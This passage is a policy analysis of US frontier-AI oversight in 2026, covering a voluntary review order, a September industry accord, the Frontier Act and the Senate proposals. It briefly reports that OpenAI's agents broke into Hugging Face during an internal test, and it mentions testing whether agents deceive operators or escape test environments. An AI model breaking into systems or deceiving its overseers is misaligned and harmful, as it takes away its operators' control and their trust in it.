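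The companies had a lot of money at stake. At the $1 billion in annual sales assumed in the earlier cost example, a 60-day delay would cost a developer about $164 million in sales, but only if the model was otherwise ready to launch.

As Mondaq describes the process, federal agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold on it. A developer may submit a model, and if the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) finds that it meets the threshold, the developer gives the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the order gives no criteria for the choice. The order also rules out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

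The threshold is based only on hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had only ordinary hacking ability would not qualify. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't check whether a particular model should have gone through the process.

According to PPC Land, Trump's order has the same logic as the Biden-era review, since in both cases the government wants to see powerful models before the public does. Officials could learn more under Trump's order, because they would test the model themselves instead of reading the developer's results. But they would see only what developers choose to submit.

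The agencies had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework. According to the consultant Goryachev (2026) in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, the White House reviewed the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The framework includes the 30-day window, trusted partners and confidentiality terms. Taking part in the review did not commit any of the four companies to submitting its next model.

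Critics disagreed about whether the order did too little or too much. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order was not really voluntary and could give officials more and more control over how companies build models. Mondaq partly agrees with Thierer, warning developers that refusing to take part might bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputation. The risk of refusing is greatest for companies that sell to the government or need its goodwill.

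### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, after a lunch at the White House, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a one-page accord with Trump. Crowell & Moring list its four layers of control:

- internal controls that watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, both in training and in use, and keep models from hacking or reaching systems they should not;
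- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

Trump called these standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord set no dates, but officials and the companies added some on 3 December, CNA reported. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and its board committee "will aim to" meet to review compliance.

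The companies are therefore due to hire auditors up to a month before they settle the minimum standards. An auditor could help write the standards during that month, but it would then be judging its own work.

The table compares the accord with the first White House pledge.

| | Pledge of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Red-team major new models | Monitor models during training and deployment |
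| Outside checks | Independent experts help to attack the model | An auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Board duties | None | An independent committee oversees the controls |
| Public reporting | A report on each significant release | Not among the four layers |
| Enforcement | None | None |

The accord improves on the pledge by making directors responsible for safety and by covering models in training. The 2023 commitment to test covered only public releases. The wider scope matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. But none of the four layers requires a company to finish any test before it releases a model. A company could skip its uplift trial, and an auditor could still confirm that every control worked as designed.

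All the signatories except SpaceX also made the earlier promises, which they have not withdrawn.

Eleven of the 16 companies that signed the earlier pledge are missing from the accord: Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Microsoft, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Most of them don't build frontier models, so their absence matters little. But Microsoft and Amazon train their own large models, and neither has promised to hire an auditor or set up a board committee under the accord.

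### The case for pledges

People who prefer pledges argue first that pledges take effect sooner than laws. The accord gave the companies about three months to hire auditors, while the Frontier Act, the main bill in the House, would give them a year. If Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, the first audit would be due on 1 March 2028, 14 months after the accord's deadline. The bill's other outside check would take longer. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for licensing the checkers, and the companies would then have up to a year from the first licence to hire one. That deadline could fall in late August 2028 or later, and developers will have released many new models by then.

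This is a good argument for having a pledge now, but a weaker one against also passing a law, because the pledge could apply until the law took effect. The Biden White House described its 2023 pledge, now more than three years old, as this kind of bridge to government action.

Supporters also value flexibility. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force that Trump set up after the accord. He expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and points to finance, where banks and other firms helped the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission develop their risk models. The comparison doesn't favour pledges as much as he suggests, because both regulators had legal powers over the firms, so a bank that disliked the result could not simply leave the discussion.

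Trump's own argument is mostly about China. In May he said the United States was ahead and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The strength of this argument depends on whether a rule delays releases. If an American company had to wait a month before every release, it could lose customers and a Chinese rival could catch up a little. Publishing a framework or paying an auditor need not delay a release, so the argument has little bearing on most of what the state laws require.

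Another reason is the fear of a licensing regime. Some officials had compared their plans for AI with the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale, and both versions of Trump's order ruled that out. But Thierer's criticism shows a difficulty with relying on pledges to avoid such a regime. An official who presses a company informally doesn't have to give written reasons, meet a deadline or defend the decision in court. A statute can require all three, so someone who worries about arbitrary control has some reason to prefer a carefully limited law.

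### What the Frontier Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act on 23 July. It divides developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations into three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. All of them would have to publish a report with each new frontier model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years would also have to write and follow a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

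The developer would still run the tests under its own framework, as in California. But an official in the department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how far a company could protect itself by promising less.

The auditor would check each year whether the developer had followed its framework. The licensed verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. It would report at least every six months to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a bad report. The developer would choose both the auditor and the verifier, and would probably pay them. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would forbid the developer from making an auditor's fee depend on the result.

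The verifier would apply an unusual standard, under which a model's risks are acceptable if its expected benefits exceed its expected harm. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple calculation the model passes. At a 6% chance, the expected loss is $60 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 6%. The standard would also allow a more useful model to be more dangerous.

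Neither the auditor nor the verifier could stop a release, but a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court.

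Penalties would be far heavier than California's, because each day would count as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. Google published its full test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 days after release. For a covered model, the same delay could lead to fines of up to $34 million.

One weakness of the bill is that the Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If more efficient training brought frontier models below the threshold, only Congress could lower it to cover them again.

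### The Senate talks and Anthropic's draft

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of their plan. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The company could challenge the decision in federal court.

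The senators could not agree on who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of a role for "independent judges". *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of the White House accord that the talks were at a standstill.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of those talks and published her own principles in October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) explains that, under her plan, NIST would write the standards, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously. An aide suggested dividing the work by subject. Government experts might test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, where secrecy matters, and private testers might check whether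 agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This would help settle the dispute between Klobuchar and Cruz.

Anthropic has written its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

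If a court needed 30 days to decide, a dangerous model could stay on sale throughout under Anthropic's draft. Under the Frontier Act, the secretary could take a model off sale before the court ruled, but the developer would lose a month's revenue from it if the secretary turned out to be wrong.

| | Who tests or checks | Who can stop a release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
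| June 2026 order | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | The developer | In force |
| September 2026 accord | The developer's team, then an auditor it hires | The developer | First deadline 31 December |
| Frontier Act | The developer, then an auditor and, for the largest, a licensed verifier | Secretary of commerce, subject to review | In the House; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Senate talks | Disputed | The government, subject to a court challenge | No agreed bill |
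| Cantwell's principles | Government and outside groups | Not settled | No bill text in October |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | A court, at the government's request | Anthropic promised changes |

### Why do developers ask for a law?

OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 in August 2026 and for legislation from Congress in September. Anthropic has also drafted federal legislation, so two of the companies with the most to lose from a federal law are asking for one.

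One explanation for developers' support for binding rules is that each wants its rivals to bear the same costs. Anthropic, for example, pointed to its competitors when it dropped its promise to pause. A less flattering explanation is that large companies want rules that small ones can't afford to follow. The Frontier Act offers little support for this, because it would require a verifier only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, and so would burden the leading developers most.

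The other explanation is that developers want weak federal rules to replace stronger state ones. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws, though the company called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. OpenAI has argued since 2024 that this kind of regulation should be left to Congress, but its August request that California tighten its rules is harder to explain this way.

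The Frontier Act as introduced would also override the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The largest developers would have duties at least as heavy as today's, because the bill adds a verifier, emergency orders and daily penalties. But states could no longer go further, for example by adopting the powers that California's agencies proposed in November. The bill would also reduce the duties of some companies. One with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years could have the full duties in California but only a reporting duty under the federal bill.

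Developers' reactions to Trahan's rewrite may show which explanation is closer to the truth. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. A developer that mainly wants the law to bind its rivals therefore has little reason to object, while one that mainly wants relief from state laws would gain almost nothing.

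### The votes in the next Congress

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December. He has not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she may go ahead without him. If a bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January, it lapses and its sponsors have to start again.

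Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Cruz said he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Democrats also have to decide whether a new committee should handle AI, which some incoming committee leaders oppose.

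The administration may take a small step on its own. Clayton's task force has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027, the day after the accord's last deadline. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the task force's charter reportedly proposes examining whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. This duty would be narrower than the one Trump revoked, because developers would have to report these events but not their test results.
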